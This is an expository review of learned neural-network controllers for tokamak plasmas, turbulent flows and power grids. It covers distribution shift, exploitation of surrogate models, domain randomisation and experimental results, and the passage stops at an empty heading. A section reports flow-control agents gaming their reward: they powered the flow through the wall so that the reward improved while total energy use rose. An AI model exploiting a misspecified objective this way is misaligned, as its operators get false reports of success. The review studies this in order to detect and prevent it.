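# When learned controllers for physical systems can be trusted outside their training regime

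## What a learned controller is and what its training regime covers

A controller keeps a machine doing what its operators want by measuring the machine and adjusting it. Thermostats and cruise control are familiar examples. In a learned controller, the rule that turns measurements into adjustments is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters a computer tuned by trial and error or from examples, rather than a rule written by an engineer. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran the magnetic coils of a working fusion experiment, and other groups have trained them for fluid flows and simulated power grids. Such controllers can do very well under the conditions they were trained for, but it is much less clear what they do under other conditions, or what would justify relying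 on them there.

Control engineers call the machine being controlled the plant. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, defines feedback as connecting two dynamical systems so that each influences the other. The system runs in closed loop when the connection forms a cycle, and in open loop when that cycle is broken. A closed loop can correct for things nobody modelled. For example, cruise control holds a car's speed on a hill without a map of the hill because it acts on the gap between actual and desired speed. But feedback can also create instability. When someone adjusts the temperature of a shower with slow pipes, each correction takes effect late and overshoots, which prompts a bigger correction the other way.

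Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the loop with equations that, give or take a letter, look like this:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k, z_k)$$

Here $k$ counts time steps and $x$ is the state, meaning everything about the plant that matters for its future. The sensors turn the state into measurements $y$, with some noise $v$. The policy $\pi$ turns the measurements and the current target $z$ into a command $u$, and the plant moves to its next state under that command and any disturbance $w$. A bad command therefore affects the policy's own next input, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next photograph it receives.

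Reinforcement learning is one way to find $\pi$. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, use the words agent, environment and action for what engineers call controller, plant and control signal. At each step the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores how things are going. One of their examples is a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria. The actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, the state comes from thermocouples and other sensors plus a list of ingredients, and the reward is the rate at which the vat produces the useful chemical. Training consists of many runs, called episodes. The algorithm tries commands, partly at random, and shifts the policy's parameters towards those that led to a high value of

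$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k} r_k\Big]$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The policy usually receives an observation rather than the state itself, and that observation may capture only a small part of the state, such as a few wall pressure readings from an entire turbulent flow. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the motors and sensors. A policy therefore adapts during training to the delays and quirks of one set of hardware as well as to the physics. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the closed-loop guarantees that come with each family of methods, and for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant they list "none intrinsic".

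### Three plants and their equations

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into ions and electrons. A controller sets the voltages on the coils that shape the field. Physicists can describe the plasma's position and outline well. The magnetic force balances the pressure gradient, $J \times B = \nabla p$, and the ring's symmetry reduces this balance to the two-dimensional Grad-Shafranov equation. Some control loops need a new solution within hundreds of microseconds, according to *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025). Physicists can describe heat transport less well. Small-scale turbulence carries most of the heat, and the simulator that Degrave and colleagues used leaves out how heating reshapes the pressure and current profiles, substituting polynomials with two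 free parameters. The onset of instabilities is even harder to predict. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues used a controller to avoid one such instability, in which magnetic surfaces break and reconnect. At worst, it leads to a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage the machine.

The Navier–Stokes equations are well established for fluids at ordinary conditions, but solving them can take enormous amounts of computation. A turbulent flow over a wing contains eddies from the size of the wing down to fractions of a millimetre, and a solver that resolves them all runs far slower than the flow does. A controller has to keep up with the flow. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) puts the minimum sampling rate at about twice the highest frequency that matters,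 and some high-speed flows change within microseconds. Engineers therefore use a turbulence closure, an approximate formula for the eddies they don't resolve, but the predicted position of a shock wave then depends on which closure they choose. Most of the successes Jagtap surveys come from two-dimensional simulations with idealised sensors and a low Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects that largely determines how turbulent a flow is.

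Power grids look the most tractable of the three on paper, because the power-flow equations follow from circuit laws and give the load on every line from the generation, the consumption and the switch positions. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, writes grid control in the form used above, with the limit that no line may exceed its thermal rating. Circuit laws don't predict $w$, which includes swings in demand, changes in wind and sun, and forced line outages, such as when a tree falls on a line. The function $f$ is also not fully known, because the inverters that connect solar farms and batteries respond according to their makers' software, and grid operators often lack a full model of it.

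### Where the training experience comes from

If the governing equations are accurate enough, designers can train the policy in a simulator that solves them. They can then start an episode from any state, let the system fail without damaging real equipment, and choose how far the training regime extends. Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's resistivity and its two profile parameters from episode to episode, within ranges taken from earlier experiments, and withheld the values from the policy so that it had to cope with all of them. This technique is called domain randomisation. They also deliberately set part of the training regime's boundary by halting episodes that entered regions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. The weakness of training in simulation is that the policy also adapts to the solver's errors.

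When the solver is too slow or the equations are missing, engineers can use a surrogate, a model fitted to data to predict the plant's next state. Jagtap describes a case in hypersonic flow where a recurrent neural network replaced the flow solver during training. The network was fitted to data from a conventional solver, so it inherited that solver's errors and could add its own. A controller trained on a surrogate can learn to exploit such errors, even when the surrogate forecasts well. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn that a surrogate's accuracy on logged trajectories need not predict how policies optimised inside it will behave in closed loop.

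Simulators and surrogates overlap, because a simulator can contain components fitted to data. *TokaGrad* (2026), a tokamak simulator, solves equations for the transport of heat and particles but takes the strength of the turbulence from an interchangeable component, which can be an empirical formula or a neural network. A controller described as "trained on a physics simulator" may therefore have been trained on a model in which the least certain part of the physics was a fit to data.

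The remaining option is to train on records of past operation. The algorithm gets a fixed dataset and cannot try a command to see what happens. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the main difficulty is that the learned policy may encounter pairs of state and command that the dataset barely contains. Degrave and colleagues considered using the archive of their own tokamak to improve a policy but doubted that it was diverse enough. Different coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape, and there may be no data at all for a new shape. Collecting useful data also requires a policy that is already good. Operators try to stay away from the plant's limits, so records near those limits are likely to be sparse.

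### Five ways of leaving the training regime

The training regime is the set of states, targets, plant properties, sensors and actuators that training covered. A condition is out-of-distribution if it lies outside that set, or is so rare within it that training included almost no examples of it. Conditions can change and still be in-distribution. The evening rise in grid demand, for example, is in-distribution for a policy trained on many evenings, but demand may become out-of-distribution if a large new factory alters the pattern.

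| Departure | What differs in the loop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New targets | $z$ | An operator asks for a plasma shape that no training episode contained. |
| Changed plant | $f$, or the usual range of $w$ | A wind tunnel runs at ten times the Reynolds number of the simulations. |
| Changed or failed sensors | $h$ or $v$ | A pressure probe drifts and reads a little high. |
| Changed or failed actuators | the effect of $u$ | A coil's power supply sticks at zero current. |
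| States the policy brings about itself | only the $x$ that the loop visits | A policy trained on records combines coil voltages as no past operator did, and the plasma drifts somewhere the records never went. |

The stuck power supply is a real fault that, Degrave and colleagues report, can happen on their machine when a coil's current changes sign and the requested voltage is too low. They knew about it, so they penalised currents near zero during training. This brought a condition that might have fallen outside the training regime within it, but the remedy works only for faults someone has anticipated.

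Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) classify the last row differently in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They reserve the term distributional shift for cases where some part of the interaction works differently, and they treat a policy that moves outside its dataset as a problem of data coverage. The distinction is sensible, but the plasma can hit the wall in both cases, so anyone assessing reliability has to consider both. Their scheme also has an entry that the table lacks, for a policy that behaves differently because it runs at lower numerical precision or on other hardware. Engineers can check for that on a test bench before the controller runs the plant.

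It is important to distinguish between kinds of departure from the training regime, because robustness to one is little evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues recalculated published results for a simulated running robot whose policy had trained without noise and scored 5,751 in clean conditions. Random noise of a fixed size on its measurements cut the score to 901, a loss of 84%, while noise of the same nominal size on its commands cut it to 3,790, a loss of 34%. As they point out, the same nominal size need not mean the same severity, so this does not show that sensor faults are worse in general. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 algorithms designed for robustness more broadly, under 273 kinds and strengths of perturbation. These algorithms beat the standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the perturbations grew, and the kind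 of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. Neither study involved a plasma, a flow or a grid, so the numbers do not carry over to those systems, but the need to specify what a controller is robust to surely does.

A departure from the training regime can also be hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues imagine a robot that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the correct side. Then the robot begins starting on the left only 30% of the time, and at the same time the camera is mirrored. The camera still shows the robot on the left in 70% of cases, so someone who monitored only the statistics of the starting images would find nothing wrong until the robot moved.

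### Tracking, safety and the question to answer

*Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of Lund University lecture slides, lists four requirements for a controller: it should reduce the effect of disturbances, limit the measurement noise fed into the plant, make the loop insensitive to variations in the plant, and make the output follow commands. Published results for learned controllers often lead with the last of these, reported as tracking error, which is how far an output such as a plasma's outline or an aircraft's lift was from its target on average.

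Safety is distinct from tracking performance. Schoellig and colleagues express performance as an objective $J$ to minimise and safety as separate constraints $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$ that must hold, such as a maximum coil current or line loading. A controller can keep a plasma within a centimetre of its target shape while a coil current rises to its limit. A controller that ramps the plasma down gently at the first sign of trouble may be safe, even though it tracks the target very badly.

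A system can satisfy every constraint now and still be in a state that leads to a violation no command can prevent, as Schoellig and colleagues point out. For example, a car doing 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. Safety therefore requires what control theorists call a forward invariant set, a region inside the constraints that the plant never leaves if it starts there.

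Subtracting a large penalty from the reward for each safety violation helps, but the algorithm maximises the average reward. Suppose a disaster carries a penalty of 1,000 points and happens once in 10,000 episodes. This lowers the average by only 0.1 points per episode, so a riskier way of tracking that gains 0.2 points per episode still gives a higher average. A common variant limits the expected total of the penalties instead of subtracting them from the reward, but that total is also an average.

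What one would like to be able to assert about a learned controller is this:

$$\Pr\big[\, g(x_k, u_k) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } k \le T \,\big] \ \ge\ 1 - \delta \qquad \text{for every departure in } D$$

A complete claim that a controller can be trusted states for which departures $D$, over what period $T$, and with what probability the plant stays within its limits, and what evidence supports this. Leaving any of these out can make the claim seem much stronger than it is. For example, a tokamak controller with a 99% chance of staying within limits for one discharge (a single run) has a 63% chance of at least one violation over a hundred independent discharges. $D$ is the hardest to specify because it has to describe conditions that training did not cover. If trusted equations exist, an engineer can change a parameter in them and calculate what the plant would do. Without them, the plant's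 behaviour outside the data is also unknown.

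## How a policy exploits the errors of a learned simulator

Engineers fit the surrogate, $\hat f$, to recorded state transitions, and an optimiser trains a policy inside it. As the policy improves, it steers the simulated plant into states that score well. The records often contain few of these states because no earlier controller could reach them. The surrogate still outputs predictions there, but nothing checks them against the plant during training. If the policy were trained on the plant itself, a command that looked promising but turned out badly would lower the reward, and the optimiser would move away from it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that training inside a model lacks this correction.

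Researchers call the result model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, defines it as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to collect a high return that does not carry over to the real environment. Choosing the highest-scoring policy can be enough to cause this. Suppose a surrogate scores a hundred equally good policies, with independent random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one point. The top scorer will look about 2.5 points better than it is, because its error was the most favourable. A real optimiser compares far more than a hundred candidates, and a surrogate's errors are usually systematic, which makes them easier to find repeatedly.

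If $\hat R(\pi)$ is the return that the surrogate predicts for a policy and $R(\pi)$ the return on the plant, then *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) expresses exploitation as a bounded overestimate:

$$\hat R(\pi) - R(\pi) \le C$$

$C$ depends on the time horizon and on the worst mismatch between surrogate and plant in the region where the policy uses the surrogate. Average error on held-out records is weak evidence about that worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order.

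### How small errors grow

Suppose the surrogate's prediction for one step ahead is off by at most $e$, at every state and for every command. Let $L$ measure sensitivity: two states a distance $d$ apart end up at most $Ld$ apart one step later under the same command. (Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant.) After one step the prediction is off by at most $e$. The second prediction starts from this slightly wrong state, so the old error becomes at most $Le$, and a new error of up to $e$ comes on top. Writing $E_H$ for the error after $H$ steps,

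$$E_H \le L\,E_{H-1} + e \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \neq 1)$$

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this that also covers plants with random behaviour. They showed that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so it isn't just excessive caution. With $e = 0.01$ it gives:

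| Sensitivity $L$ | Error bound after 5 steps | Error bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 11.6 |

If the state normally varies over a range of about 1, an error of 0.1 is tolerable, but with an error bound of 11.6 the prediction guarantees nothing. The two plants differ by only 0.2 in $L$ and are almost indistinguishable over five steps.

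Unstable plants, such as a broom balanced on a palm, are the hard case because small deviations grow unless a controller counteracts them, so $L > 1$. The bound of Asadi and colleagues uses the smaller of the plant's $L$ and the surrogate's, so fitting a very smooth surrogate lowers the $L$ in the bound but raises $e$. If two states are a distance $d$ apart, and the plant stretches that distance by a factor of 1.1 while the surrogate shrinks it by a factor of 0.9, the surrogate must be wrong by at least $0.1d$ at one of them. Turbulent and shock-dominated flows cause similar trouble. Jagtap observes that surrogates lose much of their advantage in these flows because small errors compound, and that a shock shifts with small changes in speed or angle of attack.

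The bound applies to a fixed sequence of commands, whereas a policy reacts to measurements, which can greatly reduce error growth. For example, the plant $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + 0.4u_k$ diverges when $u_k = 0$, but with $u_k = -0.5x_k$ it becomes $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$, and errors shrink. However, this relies on the surrogate modeling the effect of the command correctly. If the surrogate contains $1.0u_k$ instead of $0.4u_k$, then $u_k = -0.2x_k$ also gives $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$ in the surrogate, but the plant becomes $x_{k+1} = 1.02x_k$ and slowly diverges.

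The bound also requires the error to be below $e$ everywhere, including where there is no data, and policy optimisation readily finds the places where the error is larger.

### Convection cells that the data left out

A fluid heated from below and cooled from above forms rolls called convection cells. In *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Plotzki and Peitz, 2026), a policy is trained to weaken the convection by setting the temperatures of 12 heaters along the bottom, with their average fixed. The score is the Nusselt number, the ratio of total heat transport to transport by conduction alone, so lower is better and the minimum is 1.

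Plotzki and Peitz trained two surrogates with the same design, a network that compresses the temperature and velocity fields into 200 numbers and advances these linearly in time. They trained one on 3,300 simulated episodes with random heater commands, and the other during policy training, on full simulations driven by the improving policy. They tested every finished policy in 20 runs of the full simulator.

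| Where the policy trained | Nusselt number | Policy training time |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.00 | – |
| Random-action surrogate | 3.31 | 6 min |
| Policy-aware surrogate | 2.97 | 17 min |
| Full simulator | 2.74 | 4 h 11 min |
| Random-action surrogate, then full simulator | 2.73 | 3 h 6 min |
| Policy-aware surrogate, then full simulator | 2.75 | 2 h 24 min |

The random-action surrogate delivered about 55% of the improvement available from the full simulator, and the policy-aware one about 82%. The gap arose because good policies merge the initial four cells into two larger ones, which carry less heat, but the random-heating records contain very few two-cell states. The surrogate fitted to those records could not predict such states, and the policy trained on it stopped improving after about 200,000 interactions.

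Collecting data from the current policy let the policy-aware surrogate predict two-cell states, but made it worse at the four-cell states where every episode begins. The policy trained on it also learned more slowly at first. Plotzki and Peitz suspect that the surrogate had overfitted to optimised commands.

The training times somewhat overstate the surrogates' advantage. The random-action dataset holds 1.32 million steps, while training directly in the full simulator took 400,000 interactions, and the six-minute training time cannot include generating that dataset. A surrogate does save time if many training runs share it. Exploitation was mild here, as both surrogates produced policies far better than no control. But the flow was two-dimensional and only moderately convective, and exploitation might be worse in a harder flow.

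### An accurate gradient and a harmful controller

A surrogate can also pass a demanding test and still yield a policy that does harm, as Kong and Fresca (2026) found in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*. Their main example is a cylinder in a stream at a Reynolds number of 100. The cylinder sheds vortices alternately from its two sides, which makes the lift force on it oscillate, and the controller can rotate it. The objective, where lower is better, is average drag plus 0.2 times the average size of the lift:

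$$J = \overline{C_D} + 0.2\,\overline{|C_L|}$$

Their optimiser improves the policy by differentiating through the surrogate. It therefore depends on the action gradient, the derivative of $J$ with respect to the command. A surrogate can follow the flow closely and still get this derivative wrong, much like the toy surrogate above with 1.0 in place of 0.4. Kong and Fresca measured the true value by running the full flow solver twice from the same state $x$, with the command $a$ nudged up and then down by a small $\epsilon$:

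$$g(x,a) = \frac{J_H(x, a+\epsilon) - J_H(x, a-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $J_H$ is the objective over the next $H$ control steps, with $H = 25$ for the cylinder. They call the comparison with the surrogate's derivative an audit, and they set the pass criteria in advance. At eight held-out states spread over one shedding cycle, the surrogate's gradient had a correlation of 0.996 with the measured gradient and the correct sign at every state.

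Policies optimised through this surrogate nevertheless performed 0.52% worse than no control, averaged over the best of eight iterations from each of three training runs. The final iterations were 1.25% worse. The policies rotated the cylinder hardest at the wrong time, at phases between 77° and 122° of the 360° shedding cycle, whereas the measured gradients put the best moment between 124° and 163°. The audit had tested small, constant rotations around zero, but the optimised policies behaved quite differently.

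Compounding error cannot be the whole explanation, because the same bad timing appeared when Kong and Fresca shortened the horizon to a single step. Adding a penalty that pushed each command to have the same sign as the surrogate's local gradient didn't help either, and left the timing at around 67° to 72°.

Starting from a simple control law did help. The surrogate's gradient varied over the shedding cycle roughly like a cosine, so Kong and Fresca fitted a law with a single cosine to it,

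$$a_{\text{law}}(t) = 0.2\cos\big(\varphi(t) - 164^\circ\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the shedding phase. They trained a neural policy to imitate this law and only then optimised it through the surrogate, with an anchor penalty for straying from the law. Leaving out a further cost on large commands, the quantity to minimise was

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat J_H(\pi) + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\big\|\pi(o_k) - a_{\text{law}}(o_k)\big\|^2\Big]$$

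where $\hat J_H$ is the surrogate's prediction and $o_k$ the policy's observation. With $\lambda$ at 1, 10 or 100, the timing stayed within 3° of the law's. Even when they reduced $\lambda$ gradually to zero during training, the finished policies improved $J$ by 3.33%. The failed runs lacked both the good starting point and the penalty, so the comparison does not fully separate the two. In a second flow, past a cluster of three cylinders, reducing the penalty to zero cut the improvement from 17.10% to 9.18%, so a good start is not always enough.

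The law on its own improved $J$ by 3.83% in the single-cylinder flow, more than the neural policy did, and it kept working without refitting at Reynolds numbers up to 250. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the full solver, on a limited budget, improved $J$ by 0.21% on average, but its runs varied so much that the difference from the law was not statistically significant. Repeating the whole procedure from three random starts gave 143.5°, 164.3° and 146.0°, so 164° was not the only possible result. An exploratory search found that 200° did better, at 4.95%, which shows that the anchor kept the policy reasonably good but did not find the optimum.

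Two of their other results suggest that the audit is necessary, though not sufficient. For the three cylinders, a surrogate that read only nine force and actuator values predicted the objective with a correlation of 0.9996, but its action gradient had a correlation of 0.459 with the measured one. The nine readings left out the state of the wake, which determines how the flow responds to a rotation. A control law built from this surrogate worsened the objective by 18%, while the same kind of law built from a surrogate that passed the audit improved it by 16%.

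In a chaotic one-dimensional equation, a gradient model passed its audit around a fixed reference controller. But the correlation fell to roughly zero around the commands that two new controllers built from such models applied, and the quantity these controllers were meant to minimize was more than six times as high as under a conventionally trained controller. An audit therefore has to cover the commands the finished controller will use, which are not known until that controller has been built.

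### Exploiting the reward in an accurate simulator

A policy can exploit its reward even when the simulator solves the right equations. *Drag reduction or reward hacking?* (Cavallazzi, Pérez-Cuadrado and Pinelli, 2026) studied turbulent flow along a wall, where a controller blows and sucks fluid through many small patches to reduce friction. The reward was the fall in the pressure gradient needed to keep the fluid moving. But blowing against pressure does work on the fluid, and two of the learned controllers supplied power to the flow through the wall. The pressure gradient fell a great deal, while the total energy dissipated rose.

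Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction*, write out the energy account in a follow-up:

$$\varepsilon = -\langle \partial_x p\rangle\, U_b \;-\; \frac{1}{h}\,\langle w_w\, p\rangle$$

The pump supplies the first term, the pressure gradient times the mean flow speed $U_b$. The controller supplies the second, which depends on how the blowing velocity $w_w$ correlates with the wall pressure $p$. Here $h$ is the half-height of the channel. The original reward counted only the first term. If pumping power fell from 100 units to 70 while the wall supplied 40, the reward would show a 30% saving even though total power had risen by 10%. Penalizing the strength of the blowing does not fix this, because the power also depends on the pressure at the moment of blowing.

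Cavallazzi and colleagues scored the corrected controller on the true wall power. They also gave it memory and wider sensing, and fixed how training assigned credit to individual patches. The controller achieved a conservative 17%.

The omitted term can be large enough to matter even in controllers that save energy. Tonti and Vinuesa (2026), in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction*, compared four learned policies that reduced drag by similar amounts, between 31.9% and 34.4%. The power they used for control ranged from 0.43% to 5.90% of the uncontrolled drag. A smooth training curve is also weak evidence that a policy works well. In *Toward fully stabilized flow control using deep reinforcement learning* (2026), the reward converged smoothly while one agent pushed its jets to their limits, which lowered drag but drove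 lift to its maximum. Redesigning the reward and adding measurements fixed the problem.

A test that counts all the energy can still overstate the saving if it is too short. In the follow-up, an optimiser that scored net energy saving over about 30 time units selected a large travelling wave with a predicted saving of 28.6%. Over 100 time units, the wave saved 25.8%, no more than a smoother controller that had scored lower in the short test, and it put three times as much power through the wall.

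Training or optimisation can also exploit the size of the simulated domain and the errors of the numerical method. Cavallazzi and colleagues cite an older study in which an optimised flexible wall cut drag by about 8% in the domain used for its design but increased drag in one twice as long. Jagtap warns that an agent may learn to stabilise a smeared shock or another solver artefact that does not occur in real flows.

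### What the standard remedies can and cannot do

The most common protection against surrogate errors is an ensemble. Engineers fit $N$ surrogates to the same data, with different random starting parameters or different samples of the records, and calculate their average prediction and their disagreement:

$$\mu(x,u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat f_i(x,u), \qquad \sigma^2(x,u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\hat f_i(x,u) - \mu(x,u)\big\|^2$$

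Where data are plentiful the members should agree, and where data are sparse they are free to differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, accordingly treats agreement as grounds for confidence and disagreement as a warning of extrapolation. A pessimism penalty builds this warning into training by replacing the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(x,u) = r(x,u) - \lambda\,\sigma(x,u)$$

so that a policy has to expect a large gain before it enters uncertain territory. Researchers have compared penalised methods on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* describes a stricter alternative, which is to use the surrogate only where its uncertainty is below a threshold.

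Both approaches need a number, $\lambda$ or the threshold, that cannot be chosen well from the data alone, because the choice depends on how disagreement relates to actual error. Both can also make the policy less effective. In the convection problem, a strong penalty on the random-action surrogate would probably have made the policy safer to trust but worse at controlling the flow, because the data had little coverage of two-cell states and the penalty would have discouraged merging the cells.

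Short rollouts limit how much the simulator's errors compound. The optimiser starts from recorded states and simulates only a few steps from each. For the unstable plant in the table above, this cuts the error bound from 11.6 to 0.06. On one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns, and attributes this to a short horizon and to replanning at every step. But a policy trained with short rollouts needs a separate estimate of what happens after the horizon, and that estimate is usually learned too. Short rollouts can also leave the main problem unsolved, as with the cylinder policies, which went wrong with a horizon of one step.

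The convection study supports another remedy, which is to retrain on new data. Engineers run the current policy on the plant, add the results to the records, refit the surrogate and train the policy again. A bad round in a simulator wastes only computing time, but on a tokamak it could cause a disruption, and each round requires running a policy that still has the flaws the new data is meant to fix. Other groups restrict the surrogate, for instance to smoother functions or sparse equations, which leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit.

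The main objection to ensembles is that their members can all make the same error, which produces no disagreement. Kong and Fresca left a disagreement penalty out of their method because surrogates trained on the same data can share the same false gradient.

The toy plant from earlier, $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + 0.4u_k$, shows how bad this can get. Suppose all its records come from an operator who always chose $u_k = -0.5x_k$. Every recorded transition then satisfies $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$, and the data cannot reveal how much of this is due to the command. A linear surrogate fitted with a slight penalty on large coefficients, which is a routine precaution, comes out as

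$$\hat x_{k+1} = 0.72x_k - 0.36u_k$$

This surrogate matches the records almost perfectly but gets the sign of the command's effect wrong. Ten such surrogates, each fitted to a different portion of the records, would have nearly the same formula, so $\sigma$ would be close to zero for any command. In the surrogate, $u_k = 2x_k$ brings the plant to rest in one step. On the real plant, the same command gives $x_{k+1} = 1.9x_k$, so the deviation nearly doubles every step.

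Neural networks with different random starting parameters would not agree as closely, but they can still make the same error. Surrogates that read only the nine values from the three-cylinder flow would all lack the state of the wake, however many were trained. In the toy case, a check on how far a command lies from anything in the records would have flagged the problem, because the operator never pushed in that direction. An audit against a trusted solver would also have caught the error, but it needs two runs from exactly the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a running plasma.

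## Tokamak controllers trained on equation-based simulators

Magnetic control of a tokamak is close to the best case for training in simulation, because physicists trust the equations for a plasma's position and shape, and computers can solve them fast enough for training. Policies trained this way have controlled the coils of at least four tokamaks, so researchers have measurements of what happened when the machine differed from the simulator.

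### One network for 19 coils

Degrave and colleagues did their experiments on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. Its conventional control system combines separate controllers for the plasma's current, position and shape with a program that reconstructs the plasma's outline from magnetic measurements. A single neural network replaced all of this. Ten thousand times a second, it took in about 90 measurements and the operators' targets, and set the voltages of all 19 control coils. A conventional controller formed each plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. The network ran as trained in the simulator, with no tuning on the machine (zero-shot transfer).

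In a first test that varied the plasma's current, position and shape, the root-mean-square error was 0.75 cm for the outline and 0.62 kA for the current. The team considered 2 cm and 5 kA reasonable targets. A harder test used beams of fast neutral atoms to heat the plasma into H-mode, a state in which it holds its heat much better. The simulator had no model of heating, yet the outline error was only 1.4 cm. Degrave and colleagues credit domain randomisation for this robustness.

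### Domain randomisation step by step

The procedure on TCV went roughly like this:

1. The designers set ranges for the plasma's resistivity and the two profile parameters, which are its normalised pressure and a number that describes how strongly the current peaks at the centre.
2. At the start of every episode, the computer drew a value for each property independently, from a log-uniform distribution (one that gives every doubling of the value the same probability). The values then stayed fixed until the episode ended.
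3. The policy received only simulated sensor readings, with realistic noise and delay. The simulated power supplies also had a voltage offset that changed from episode to episode.
4. The learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its average reward over all these simulated plasmas.

If $\xi$ stands for the drawn values and $p$ for their distribution, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k \ \Big|\ \xi\Big]$$

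The earlier toy plant, $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + b\,u_k$ with a true $b$ of 0.4, shows how this can help. A policy $u_k = -g\,x_k$ trained only on $b = 1.0$ could learn the gain $g = 0.2$, which fails on the real plant. If $b$ varies between 0.4 and 1.0 in training, only gains between 0.25 and 2.1 stabilise every simulated plant, and all of these stabilise the real one too. But the range can also be too wide. If $b$ varies from 0.05 to 4, the plant with $b = 0.05$ is stable only for gains above 2 and the plant with $b = 4$ only for gains below 0.53, so no fixed gain stabilises both.

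A policy with memory could do better, because it could estimate $b$ from the plant's response. The TCV policy had no memory, and some quantities settled slightly off target. Degrave and colleagues suggest adding memory to remove these errors, but warn that a more powerful policy might specialise in the simulator's dynamics and transfer less well to the real tokamak.

Randomisation covers uncertainty that the simulator can represent. Degrave and colleagues ended the episode with a large negative reward when it entered a region where they knew the simulator was poor. They call this learned-region avoidance, and they also used it to train the policy to respect limits such as the maximum coil current. The method depends on someone knowing where the simulator is wrong. It also leaves the policy with no experience inside those regions, so the policy won't have learned how to get out if a disturbance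 pushes the real plasma into one. Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a tokamak that cannot tolerate them needs a protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller.

### Higher pressure on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies for DIII-D in NSFsim, a simulator that adds a simplified model of heat and particle transport to the magnetic equations. On the tokamak, the policies read raw magnetic sensor data and commanded 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second.

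In the first version of the training, each episode started with a random central temperature between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts. There was no external heating, so the plasma cooled during the episode. As a result, much of the policy's training was on cooling plasmas, although the training regime nominally included hot ones.

One policy from this version trained around a low-confinement discharge that had only short 2 MW heating pulses. In the experiment it held an H-mode plasma under continuous 7.5 MW heating, with larger errors that disappeared once the operators switched the beams off. Another policy trained around an H-mode discharge and then ran with more heating than that discharge had used. It kept the plasma's centre on target for three seconds, although its training episodes had lasted at most one second. But the centre's position did not reveal that the outer boundary had moved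 much closer to the wall. The boundary moved because the plasma pressure was higher and the policy drove 15% less total current through the coils.

For the second version, Subbotin and colleagues took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them constant for the whole episode, so high pressure lasted as long as low pressure. These policies kept the overall shape error within about 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm of its target. Changes in heating power and injections of frozen fuel pellets did not visibly move the centre. Unlike in the first version, errors showed no upward trend with pressure over the range tested.

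The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new treatment of pressure, because the second version also used a different reference discharge and 2,230 starting states, against 119 and 1,898 for the two earlier policies. Still, the trend with pressure disappeared, as one would expect if the new treatment was responsible. The error in the vertical position of the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, did not improve much and was typically about 4 cm. This point is sensitive to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which the training had not controlled.

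Subbotin and colleagues argue that the range of variation in training defines where a controller is robust, and that a power plant could treat anything outside that range as a failure and switch to machine protection. This seems sensible, but their first version shows that the range has to be the one the policy actually practised on. If the simulated plasma cools soon after the episode starts, the policy gets little practice at 5,000 electronvolts, even if the table lists that value.

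### Simpler equations on EAST and EXL-50U

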